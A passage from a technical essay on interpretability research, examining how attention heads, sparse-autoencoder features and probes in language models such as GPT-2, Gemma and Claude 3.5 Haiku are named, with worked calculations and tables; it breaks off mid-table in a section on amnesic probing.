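To study what the head writes, they calculated from its weights how attending to a single token would change all the logits. For 84.70 per cent of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten that the head suppressed most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "that" and "the". In real text, when the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24 per cent of the time, so the calculation predicted the head's actual behaviour fairly well.

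To study where the head attends, McDougall and colleagues supposed that the model was predicting a single token and calculated how strongly the head would attend to each possible earlier token. For 95.72 per cent of the vocabulary, it would attend most strongly to the token being predicted. But GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to turn its final vector into logits, so the head might just be matching similar vectors, as a duplicate token head does. To test this, they repeated the calculation, replacing the vector for the predicted token with the vector for a token the model had just read. The match was much weaker, which supports the word "predicted" in the description.

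These calculations are about idealised inputs and do not show how much of the head's work on real text is copy suppression. To measure that, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. At each point in the text, they kept its output only from the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of these outputs, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They replaced the rest with averages and compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

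$$D = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here p is the intact model's probability for each possible next token and q is the probability after the change. D is zero when they are the same. The share of the head's effect that survives is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression}}}{D_{\text{head removed}}}$$

with both values averaged over OpenWebText. "Head removed" means that the head's direct contribution to the logits has been replaced with its average. The result was 76.9 per cent. In the hundredth of cases where removing the head made the most difference, it was 88.1 per cent.

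### The remaining share

The figure of 76.9 per cent doesn't mean that about three-quarters of the head's changes to the logits are copy suppression, because D grows roughly with the square of a small error. In the "love" and "war" example, removing the head gives D = 0.122. If an ablation preserved only half of the suppression, subtracting 0.5 instead of 1, both words would have a probability of 0.5 and D would be 0.030, so the share preserved would be 75 per cent. A description can therefore score well on this measure even when it gets the size of an effect wrong, as long as the direction is right.

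The figure depends on the measure. Copy suppression preserves 82 per cent of the head's average effect on the model's loss, but 45 per cent of the absolute size of the change in loss on each token. L10H7 makes the prediction worse on nearly as many tokens as it improves, and these effects partly cancel in the average but all count in the absolute measure. L10H7 had the highest figure, 76.9 per cent, but the same kind of ablation also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, so the result is less distinctive than it sounds.

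Some of what the ablation removes is closely related to copy suppression. For example, when the head attends to "prisons", it may suppress "prison" even more. In 42 per cent of the cases with strong attention, the attended token ranked among the ten most suppressed but not first. In 90 per cent of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the same word, such as a plural or a capitalised form. McDougall and colleagues think "semantic copy suppression" may be the better name, and adopting it would need only a small correction to the description.

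How the head decides where to attend is also only partly explained. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated its attention using only the direction for each predicted token, 25 per cent of its effect remained. Including variants of the word and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61 per cent. The head therefore also uses other information from earlier layers, and they do not know what it represents. In most of the worst failures, the head had attended mainly to a capitalised word, which suggests that the calculation missed cases of copy suppression, not that the head was doing an unrelated job.

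So "copy suppression" is well supported as the main operation of L10H7, but it is not a formula that could replace the head. It also doesn't explain why the model has such a head, which is the other half of Marr's computational level. Wang and colleagues' idea about hedging may still be right. Removing L10H7's direct effect changed GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But the head may have formed to correct crude copying by earlier layers, and its effect on calibration may be a side effect. If so, McDougall and colleagues write, "copy-suppression head" would be a better name than "calibration head".

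They found signs of the same operation in other models. In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads whose attention weights fitted it best were among the three that most reduced the right answer's score in the indirect-object task. The effect was weaker in the Pythia models. They did not analyse GPT-2 Medium or the Pythia models in the same detail.

### Heads that move colours as well as names

Several of Wang and colleagues' other names also turned out to be too narrow. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, first found a version of the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium, which has 384 heads. They then looked for the circuit behind a different task. A prompt gives one worked example, then describes a new set of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2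 Medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6 per cent of the time.

In this task, duplicate token and induction heads connect the "pencil" in the question with the "pencil" in the list. "Content gatherer" heads carry information about the question to the end of the prompt, where mover heads attend to the colour words and promote them. When Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35 per cent, close to that of guessing at random among three colours. Blocking the same attention in randomly chosen heads from those layers left accuracy at about 50 per cent.

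Of the 32 heads important in at least one of the two tasks, 25 were important in both. Three inhibition heads and one negative mover head mattered only in the indirect object task, and three content gatherers mattered only in the colour task. Most of the heads that copied names in one task also copied colours in the other, so Merullo and colleagues call them simply "mover heads".

Even "copies the word it attends to" doesn't cover everything these heads do. Given "The capital of France is", four of the same mover heads helped produce the answer by attending to "France" and promoting "Paris". Earlier layers had added information about France to the vector at that position, and the heads passed on some of it. "Mover" is still a good name for the heads in this task, but "copier" would be wrong.

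The inhibition heads were active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours, including the right one. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and the negative mover to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover only | 78.1% |
| Inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
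| Both | 93.7% |

The rise in accuracy is not impressive by itself, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so directing its attention to the wrong answers was bound to help. The inhibition heads are more informative, because in the indirect-object circuit they work mainly by changing where the mover heads attend. After the intervention, the mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, as they should if "inhibition" describes a general operation. The "S" in "S-inhibition", which stands for "subject", does not apply to this task, because the colours are not grammatical subjects.

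The choice of tasks favoured this result. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because it seemed to need a strategy similar to that of the indirect-object task, and other tasks shared much less. The circuit for a task about choosing a later year had 18 components, only three of which were also in the indirect-object circuit. Names based on a family of similar tasks may therefore still be too narrow, and it is not obvious how many tasks a researcher would need to try.

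A name can also keep its meaning while the component's role changes between models. The negative movers in GPT-2 Small lower the logit of the correct name. The negative mover in GPT-2 Medium attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit, which makes it the most important single head for getting the answer right. "Negative" correctly describes the operation in both models but is wrong about the head's effect on the task in GPT-2 Medium.

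In larger versions of GPT-2, the operations carried over between tasks better than the individual heads did. A preliminary comparison of the ten most important heads in each task found five in common in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of GPT-2 XL's top ten heads for the indirect-object task also acted as movers in the colour task, though other heads mattered more there. A larger model may have several heads that can do the same job and use different ones in different tasks.

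### Induction heads and in-context learning

Induction heads have a definition that does not depend on any task. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define them by their behaviour on random tokens that repeat. An induction head must do two things:

- Prefix matching: it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- Copying: it raises the logit of the token it attends to.

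If the sequence so far is A, B, some other tokens and then A again, an induction head attends to B and promotes B as the next token. In the simplest version, an earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of B then contains a record that A came before it, which the induction head can match with the current A. The word "induction" comes from an analogy with inductive reasoning, but the definition requires only that the head attend to B and promote it, both of which can be measured.

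Olsson and colleagues also proposed the much broader idea that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large models. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th. In models of many sizes, this ability improved sharply early in training, when induction heads formed. They had strong evidence from ablations for small models without neuron layers, but they rated their evidence about most in-context learning in large models as "medium" and correlational, and warned that something else could explain the correlation.

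*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, reports that induction heads are "assumed critical" for in-context learning because the two occur together, and that the theory needs more ablation studies. "In-context learning" also has a more common meaning, which is learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. A model could get better at predicting a long article by repeating the names in it, without getting better at learning a translation task from ten examples.

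*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads that carry a compact representation of the task a prompt demonstrates. In GPT-J, these heads attended mostly to the answers in the prompt's examples, much as induction heads would. But on random repeated tokens, several of them did not show the induction pattern. Someone who had looked only at their attention on example prompts could easily have misnamed them induction heads.

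Further tests compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave every head two scores. The induction score is the head's attention to the token that induction would predict, on random sequences that repeat. For the function-vector score, they averaged the head's output over many prompts for one task. They then took prompts whose answers had been shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and inserted the average. The score is how much this helped the model to give the right answer:

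$$S_{\text{FV}} = f(\text{shuffled prompt, with the average inserted})[y] - f(\text{shuffled prompt})[y]$$

where f(…)[y] is the model's output for the right answer y. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 per cent of heads on one score did not include any of the top 2 per cent on the other. The scores were still related, because heads near the top on one usually ranked well above average on the other. This made simple ablations misleading. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores damaged learning from examples, but some of those heads also had high function-vector scores. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of damage.

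This comparison is slightly uneven because the function-vector score already measures whether a head helps a model do tasks from examples. Yin and Steinhardt tested the ablations on different tasks from those they used for scoring, which rules out heads that help only with particular tasks. Still, it is unsurprising that heads chosen for their effect on this kind of learning matter for it. The result for induction heads doesn't have this weakness, and that result is the evidence against the broad label.

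The comparison went the other way on Olsson and colleagues' measure, which is how much a model's predictions improve from the 50th token to the 500th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this improvement more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as the models grew. Whether "in-context learning head" is a true description of a head therefore depends on what its author means by in-context learning, an ambiguity that "matches a prefix and copies what followed" avoids.

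Heads can also change what they do during training, so a name given to a head partway through may no longer fit by the end. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which then fell. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. They think learning induction may help the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they also consider that the heads may combine several operations, which would lower their induction scores even if they still performed induction.

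Even an accurate name for a head's operation does not specify its role in a particular circuit. In the indirect-object circuit, induction heads help detect the repeated name, and later heads use their output as a pointer to that name's position. Wang and colleagues could not have learned this from the usual description of induction heads as predicting the next token by copying.

### Task names as provisional handles

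Despite these corrections, Wang and colleagues had reason to name the heads without waiting for better names. McDougall and colleagues needed a whole paper to describe one head out of 144, and they knew which head to examine partly because earlier work had marked it as negative. Merullo and colleagues could predict how mover heads would react in the colour task because earlier work had described how they interact with inhibition heads.

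A task name works well as a temporary label if the model, the head's number and the task are given with it. "L10H7, which lowers the right name in the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small" was true in 2022 and is still true. "Negative name mover" is shorter but leaves out those conditions. If later tests show that a restriction in the name doesn't hold, researchers can drop the corresponding word, as when "name mover" became "mover". The original observation is still worth keeping, because the name "copy suppression" alone doesn't indicate that the head lowers the right answer in this task.

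In practice, the short names are used without the conditions. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still introduces the circuit through its name mover and S-inhibition heads, which is reasonable for a study of the same task in the same model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 listed the circuit's heads by name. The answer described S-inhibition heads as suppressing the subject's logit, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that they reduce the name movers' attention to the subject. The name "S-inhibition" fits both descriptions, but they predict different results if the S-inhibition heads are removed while the name movers' attention is held fixed. The subject's logit would rise if GPT-5's description were correct, and should change little if Wang and colleagues' were.

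## Features in language models that carry out operations

Researchers changed one attention head's label from "negative name mover" to "copy suppression" after studying the head on ordinary text. Features need the same check, because people usually name a feature after a subject its activating passages share, but some features perform the same operation on numbers or words whatever the text is about. A well-documented example comes from how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers.

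### Adding 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced which features led it to answer 95. These features are among the 30 million in a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder and learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's neuron layers. To find out what each addition feature responds to, the researchers recorded its activation at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

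Researchers found two main parallel paths in a language model doing arithmetic. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other computes its last digit.

| Step | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Register a number to add | Something near 57 | Something ending in 9 |
| Combine the two numbers | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
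| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Neither path would be enough by itself.

The feature that combines 6 and 9 works like one entry in a memorised addition table. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. A researcher who named the steps from that answer would have looked for a "carry" feature. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process.

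A table entry may seem an unnecessary step, since a feature for "the sum is 5" could take its input directly from the two numbers. The way neurons combine inputs rules this out. Suppose the first number contributes u and the second contributes v, and the feature is active when the total passes a threshold. For any u and v,

$$[u(1)+v(4)]+[u(2)+v(3)]=[u(1)+v(3)]+[u(2)+v(4)]$$

A feature that adds a contribution from each digit and applies a threshold to the total cannot pick out only the sums equal to 5. The contributions for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same combined total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active on both of the first two, it must therefore also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6. The model needs an intermediate step, and features for particular pairs of digits can provide it.

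Lindsey and colleagues describe the "6 + 9" lookup feature as responding to 6 and 9 in either order. By the same argument, a feature that did this by taking both digits directly from the input would also be active on 6 + 6 or 9 + 9. Either earlier layers have already partly combined the digits, or the name "6 + 9" leaves out a sum that also activates the feature.

### The same feature in tables and citations

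On ordinary text, the 6 + 9 feature was active in many passages that contain no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues describe three:

- A table of astronomical measurements lists when each period began and ended. Earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the latest began at minute 6, so the model predicts that it ended at minute 45.
- A column of business costs goes from $26,880 to $35,820. In thousands, that is 26 plus about 9. (Lindsey and colleagues give the increase as $8,970. The last two increases in the table are $8,940, but the thousands come out the same.)
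- An academic citation refers to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995.

The label "adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9" fits all three passages and the plain sums, and it is specific enough to distinguish this feature from its neighbours. Somebody who had seen only the first passage might have called it an astronomy or "end time" feature, and somebody who had seen only the third might have called it a publication-date feature.

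The citation never mentions 1959. The researchers traced the answer to five features they recognised from plain sums and two groups of features about journals, one for journals founded around 1960 and the other for journals founded in years ending in 0. These two groups seem to supply 1959, again as a rough size and a last digit.

To test the name, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9 while the model was completing the citation. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from 9 + 9 = 18. A reader could not have predicted the new digit from the label "publication date". Suppressing the 6 + 9 feature had only a weak direct effect on the predicted token. Most of the feature's influence passed through later features for the sum, so a reader would learn little about its role from a list of the tokens it promotes directly.

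Output-based names can also fail because the model uses the same result in different ways. Given "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards saying "9", which would be right if the expression ended there. But when other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 4 + 5 features also activate later features that use 9 as an intermediate result. The name "computes 4 + 5" is accurate in both contexts because it describes the operation, whereas "say 9" would describe the features' effect in only one. The evidence is a traced graph, which Lindsey and colleagues call only "suggestive" of a general strategy.

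They found a similar separation between an operation and its input in a task about words. The model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Replacing its "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made it give a synonym in each language. Replacing the features for small size with features for heat made it give the opposite of "hot". "Antonym" therefore names an operation that applies to more than one word, although it acts on meanings and nobody has a formula for it. The synonym features had to be six times as active as in their original prompt, so the experiment took the model well outside its normal range.

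Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published cases from the successes. They also do not know how the model detects that a citation or a table calls for addition, and the name "6 + 9" describes what happens after that step.

### Rotation, lookup table or rules of thumb

Other researchers describe arithmetic in language models differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers instead of with individual features. They studied three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, on the same 10,000 sums. They propose that a model represents a number a by a point on a generalised helix:

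$$\mathrm{helix}(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

The periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. If there were only one period, the points would wind upwards in a spiral, going around once every T numbers. Because there are four, each number has a position on four circles as well as a height.

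A model that represents numbers as angles on several circles can add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle, as in the clock algorithm that small networks use for modular addition.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
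| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

As in the small networks, using several circles makes the answer less sensitive to small errors. Neighbouring answers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle with period 100, but 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum, inserted the fitted helix for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 8.34 with the real activation, 7.21 with the helix, and 6.13 with the nine directions in which the activations vary most, a comparison that has as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula cannot fit just any arrangement of numbers. Removing the helix's directions did roughly as much damage as removing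 the whole activation.

The nine general directions did better than the helix on some other GPT-J tasks: dividing by 5 and dropping the remainder (5.24 against 4.55), multiplying by 1.5 (6.65 against 5.16), and solving x − a = 0 (4.77 against 4.56). Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model may use additional structure for these tasks. "Number helix" is therefore a good name for what GPT-J uses in addition, but it may not describe everything the model represents about a number.

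Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of the steps is less certain. In their account of GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last token, neuron layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. At some layers, a helix for the sum reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 general directions did. They consider this helix, which appears in all three models, compelling evidence for the clock algorithm. However, the helix shows how a model stores the result, and a lookup table could store its result in the same form. In the small networks, the clock and pizza algorithms both placed numbers on circles, and researchers needed further tests to tell them apart.

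According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, Nikankin and colleagues claimed in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with heuristics in specific neurons rather than a definite algorithm. Each heuristic could be a simple rule that favours some answers, and the model would give the right answer because several rules favour it.

The three accounts suggest different names for a component that is active when the last digits are 6 and 9.

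| Account | Name it supports |
|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Table entry: 6 + 9 gives a last digit of 5 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Part of a rotation: 216° + 324° gives 180° on the circle with period 10 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Rule of thumb: after 6 and 9, favour answers ending in 5 |

All three names describe mathematical functions. They imply the same inputs and effect for this component, and differ mainly in what they make it part of. The result of a rotation depends only on the total angle, which is the same for 7 + 8 as for 6 + 9, but a table has a separate entry for each pair. "Rotation" can therefore describe only a group of such components, just as "numerical integration" described a group of neurons in the pizza network. A model could use table entries to carry out a rotation, in which case both names would be correct. But the claim that there is only a collection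 of rules conflicts with the clock account, because a rotation treats every pair of numbers alike, while a collection of rules may have gaps.

Mistakes may not show which account is correct. If the four circles count equally, the strongest wrong answers to 36 + 59 are 85 and 105, because each matches the right answer, 95, on three of the four. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an error in the rough path alone would also leave the last digit right and could produce the same wrong answers. The accounts also come from different models, so each may be right about its own model.

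### Values and pointers

A table entry has fixed contents, but other operations apply to whatever the prompt supplies. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, describe the difference with two terms from programming. A value is a piece of stored information, and a pointer indicates where to find one. A value-like feature is tied to fixed information, such as a fact about Paris. A pointer-like feature supports the same operation in every prompt, but what it operates on changes.

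They looked for both kinds in Gemma-2-2B, using three sparse autoencoders with about 65,000 features each, all trained on the residual stream after layer 12. For value-like features, they used questions about which country a city is in, and searched for a small set of features that could change the model's answer. For pointer-like features, they used three tasks whose answers depend entirely on the prompt:

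- Copying: a sequence of random words occurs twice, and the model has to repeat the word that followed it the first time.
- Labelling: the prompt assigns a label to a set of random trigger words, and the model has to find the trigger words among others and give the label.
- Invented rules: the prompt says that every "storpist" is a "stopin", and the model has to apply this to a new name.

A fourth task, translating words after a few examples, mixes the two kinds, because the model gets the task from the prompt but the translation from training. For each of the four tasks, Hoang and colleagues kept the features that were active on at least 90 per cent of the examples and in nearly all versions of the prompt. This left 4 to 78 features per task in each autoencoder, none of which were among the value-like features.

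Removing a whole set of features usually reduced accuracy on the task. In one autoencoder, removing nine features reduced accuracy on labelling from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine other, similarly active features left it at 93.6 per cent on average. The effect was smallest for copying, where removing five features from another autoencoder left accuracy at 95.7 per cent, compared with 98.3 per cent after removing the comparison sets. These tests do not show that every feature in a set matters.

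Hoang and colleagues then removed one feature at a time, in up to 64 contexts, and recorded how all the logits changed. They compared two runs that both used the autoencoder's reconstruction, so that its errors would not count as effects of the feature. To measure how consistent a feature's effects are, they scaled each list of logit changes to a length of 1 and averaged the similarity between every two contexts:

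$$C=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}v_i\cdot v_k$$

Here n is the number of contexts and v_i is the scaled change in context i. C is 1 if removing the feature always shifts the logits in the same direction, and close to 0 if the shifts are in unrelated directions.

A feature that copies should score close to 0 even if it works perfectly. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "apple", "car" and "river", and the feature raises the logit of whichever word the prompt tells the model to copy. Removing it changes the logits by (−1, 0, 0) when the word is "apple", (0, −1, 0) when it is "car" and (0, 0, −1) when it is "river". The dot product of any two of these is 0, so C = 0. The feature does the same thing each time, but its effects have no word or subject in common. The label "apple feature" would fit only one of the three prompts. An accurate name needs a variable, as in "raises the logit of x, where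 x is the word to copy". A formula can contain a variable, but a task-level label such as "coffee" cannot describe this feature because it has none.

Further tests checked for effects that varied within a few directions and for effects too diffuse to summarise that way. The results below are totals across the three autoencoders.

| Pattern of effects | Pointer-like features, including translation | Value-like features |
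|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| A few directions | 3 (1.3%) | 2,032 (19.1%) |
| Diffuse | 74 (31.0%) | 2,589 (24.4%) |
| Another pattern | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
| No pattern assigned | 159 (66.5%) | 5,960 (56.1%) |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

(The pointer-like total counts a feature once for each task in which it occurs. The value-like total leaves out 8,750 features that had a measurable effect in fewer than eight contexts.)

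Almost no feature of either kind has one consistent effect on the output. The two kinds differ in the second row, where value-like features much more often have effects in a few directions. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a "France" feature might favour "Japan" in one sentence and "Spanish" in another. So even when a subject label correctly describes the information a feature carries, a reader cannot predict from the label exactly which words will become less likely when the feature is removed.

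The evidence that pointer-like features carry out operations is more indirect. Of the 80 that received a pattern, 74 had diffuse effects, which is consistent with copying but also with a jumble of unrelated effects. Measuring the change in the logit of x separately in each context would test the name "copies x" more directly. The comparison is also uneven, because Hoang and colleagues chose one group by how often its features were active and the other by what its features changed. They caution that their results concern one layer of one model, and that a feature with diffuse effects on the logits could have simpler effects in the layers just after it.

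### Reading a feature's role from the weights

A feature can also affect where later attention heads attend. The tracing method of Lindsey and colleagues misses this, because it takes the attention patterns as given. In their antonym example, an important step from "antonym" to "large" seems to work by changing attention, which they present as a weakness of the method. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examine such effects without running the model on any text. They multiply a feature's weights by other weights in the model to answer four questions:

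- Which input tokens tend to activate the feature?
- Which output tokens does it promote?
- When it is active at a position, what do heads in the next layer look for from there?
- How strongly does that position attract attention from later ones?

The first two questions lead to names based on tokens. Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. By the output measure, about a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B qualified, although that share depends on the researchers' cut-offs. One feature in Gemma-2-9B promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "cold". Another promotes "Ex", "exh" and "EXC", which "semantic" describes only loosely because they share some letters but no subject.

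The last two questions identify features with a role in attention. Liu and Deng calculated how a head would divide its attention if each position contained a single feature. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95 per cent of its attention would go to ten features. They call a feature a key hub if it would receive, on average, more than 25 per cent of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most. Both names describe operations, and neither requires the feature to have a subject.

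To check the predictions, they removed each feature on the prompts that activated it most. Removing a semantic feature typically changed the logit of its top token by between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for a similar feature without such a token. Removing a query specialist typically changed attention in the chosen head at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature. For key hubs, the ratio was between 9 and 37. The weights therefore predicted real effects, but the tests did not cover prompts that activate the same features weakly.

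A feature can both recognise particular tokens and carry out an operation. In the Gemma models, features without a clear group of tokens tended to play a larger role in attention, but in the early layers of Llama 3.1-8B, features that recognise particular input tokens could play a larger role than others. A researcher who labels such a feature only by its tokens may therefore miss its role in attention.

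The method covers only direct effects on the logits and on attention in the next layer. It might not usefully describe a feature such as 6 + 9, which works mainly through later features for the sum. Tracing suits that case better, but it uses a substitute model that reproduces Claude 3.5 Haiku imperfectly, and each traced graph applies to a single prompt.

All these methods also depend on the dictionary that supplies the features. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the simplest features, those that respond to one word or its variants. Removing such a feature usually lowered the logit of its word, and the effect was statistically significant in 178 of the 208 layers tested across models and dictionaries. But the results differed between families of sparse autoencoder on the same model. In two families, the model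 depended on the feature. In a third, LlamaScope, the word recovered to within twice its original rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time. Cho and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the dictionaries were trained. Two features in the same model can therefore both deserve to be named after the same word, even if only one has a lasting effect on whether the model predicts it.

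## What a probe shows about the meaning of an activation

To train a probe, researchers choose a property, such as whether a sentence has a plural subject or whether a statement is true, and look for a pattern in the activations that predicts it. If they find one, they usually name it after the label on the training examples. The name comes before the pattern, whereas researchers name a sparse autoencoder's features after it produces them.

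### Training a linear probe

To train a linear probe, researchers run a model on labelled examples and record an activation vector **h** for each one. The probe multiplies each number in **h** by a weight and adds up the results:

$$s = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$$

The probe predicts "plural" when the score s is high and "singular" when it is low. Logistic regression, a common training method, converts the score into a probability of "plural", 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and adjusts **w** and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A simpler method sets **w** to the average activation for plural examples minus the average for singular ones.

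Suppose each activation has only two numbers. Two plural sentences give (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two singular ones give (0, 1) and (−2, 3). The averages are (3, 2) and (−1, 2), so their difference, **w**, is (4, 0), and only the first number affects the score. A researcher might call this the "plural direction". But if only the two plural sentences ended in a full stop, "full stop direction" would fit just as well, because grouping the sentences by punctuation would give the same **w**. The calculation separates the two groups but can't determine which difference between them matters.

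Researchers test a probe on examples not used to train it. They report its accuracy or its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 1 means every positive example scores higher than every negative one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed.

A high probe result meets the first of Harding's criteria, that the activations carry information about the property. It does not establish the second, that the model uses this information, or that the model has a direction for plural subjects.

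### Control tasks

One problem is that the probe may have learned the property itself, with the activations supplying only the raw material. A probe with enough neurons and training data could work out parts of speech from any activations that still identify the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same list of 45 parts of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising a tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang define

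$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do about equally well on the real task, but the largest does nearly as well on meaningless tags. Its score of 97.3 per cent on the real task is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had already sorted words into parts of speech.

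Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there.

Other researchers dispute what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has the same tag in every sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its own method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which made it look unselective, although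 other tests in the paper suggested otherwise. Both objections are reasonable, because low selectivity can result from a powerful probe or from activations that make words easy to recognise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which reflects both the probe's final accuracy and how hard the labels are to learn.

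Control tasks are most useful when they imitate a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. Position therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the probes could still be using a shortcut that the researchers didn't control for.

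### Information that the network does not use

Even when activations clearly contain a property, later layers may not use it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the directions the probe used from BERT's final activations. They repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words, and compared this with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

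Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly. (The words were visible in the input for this test, which makes the task easy.)

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
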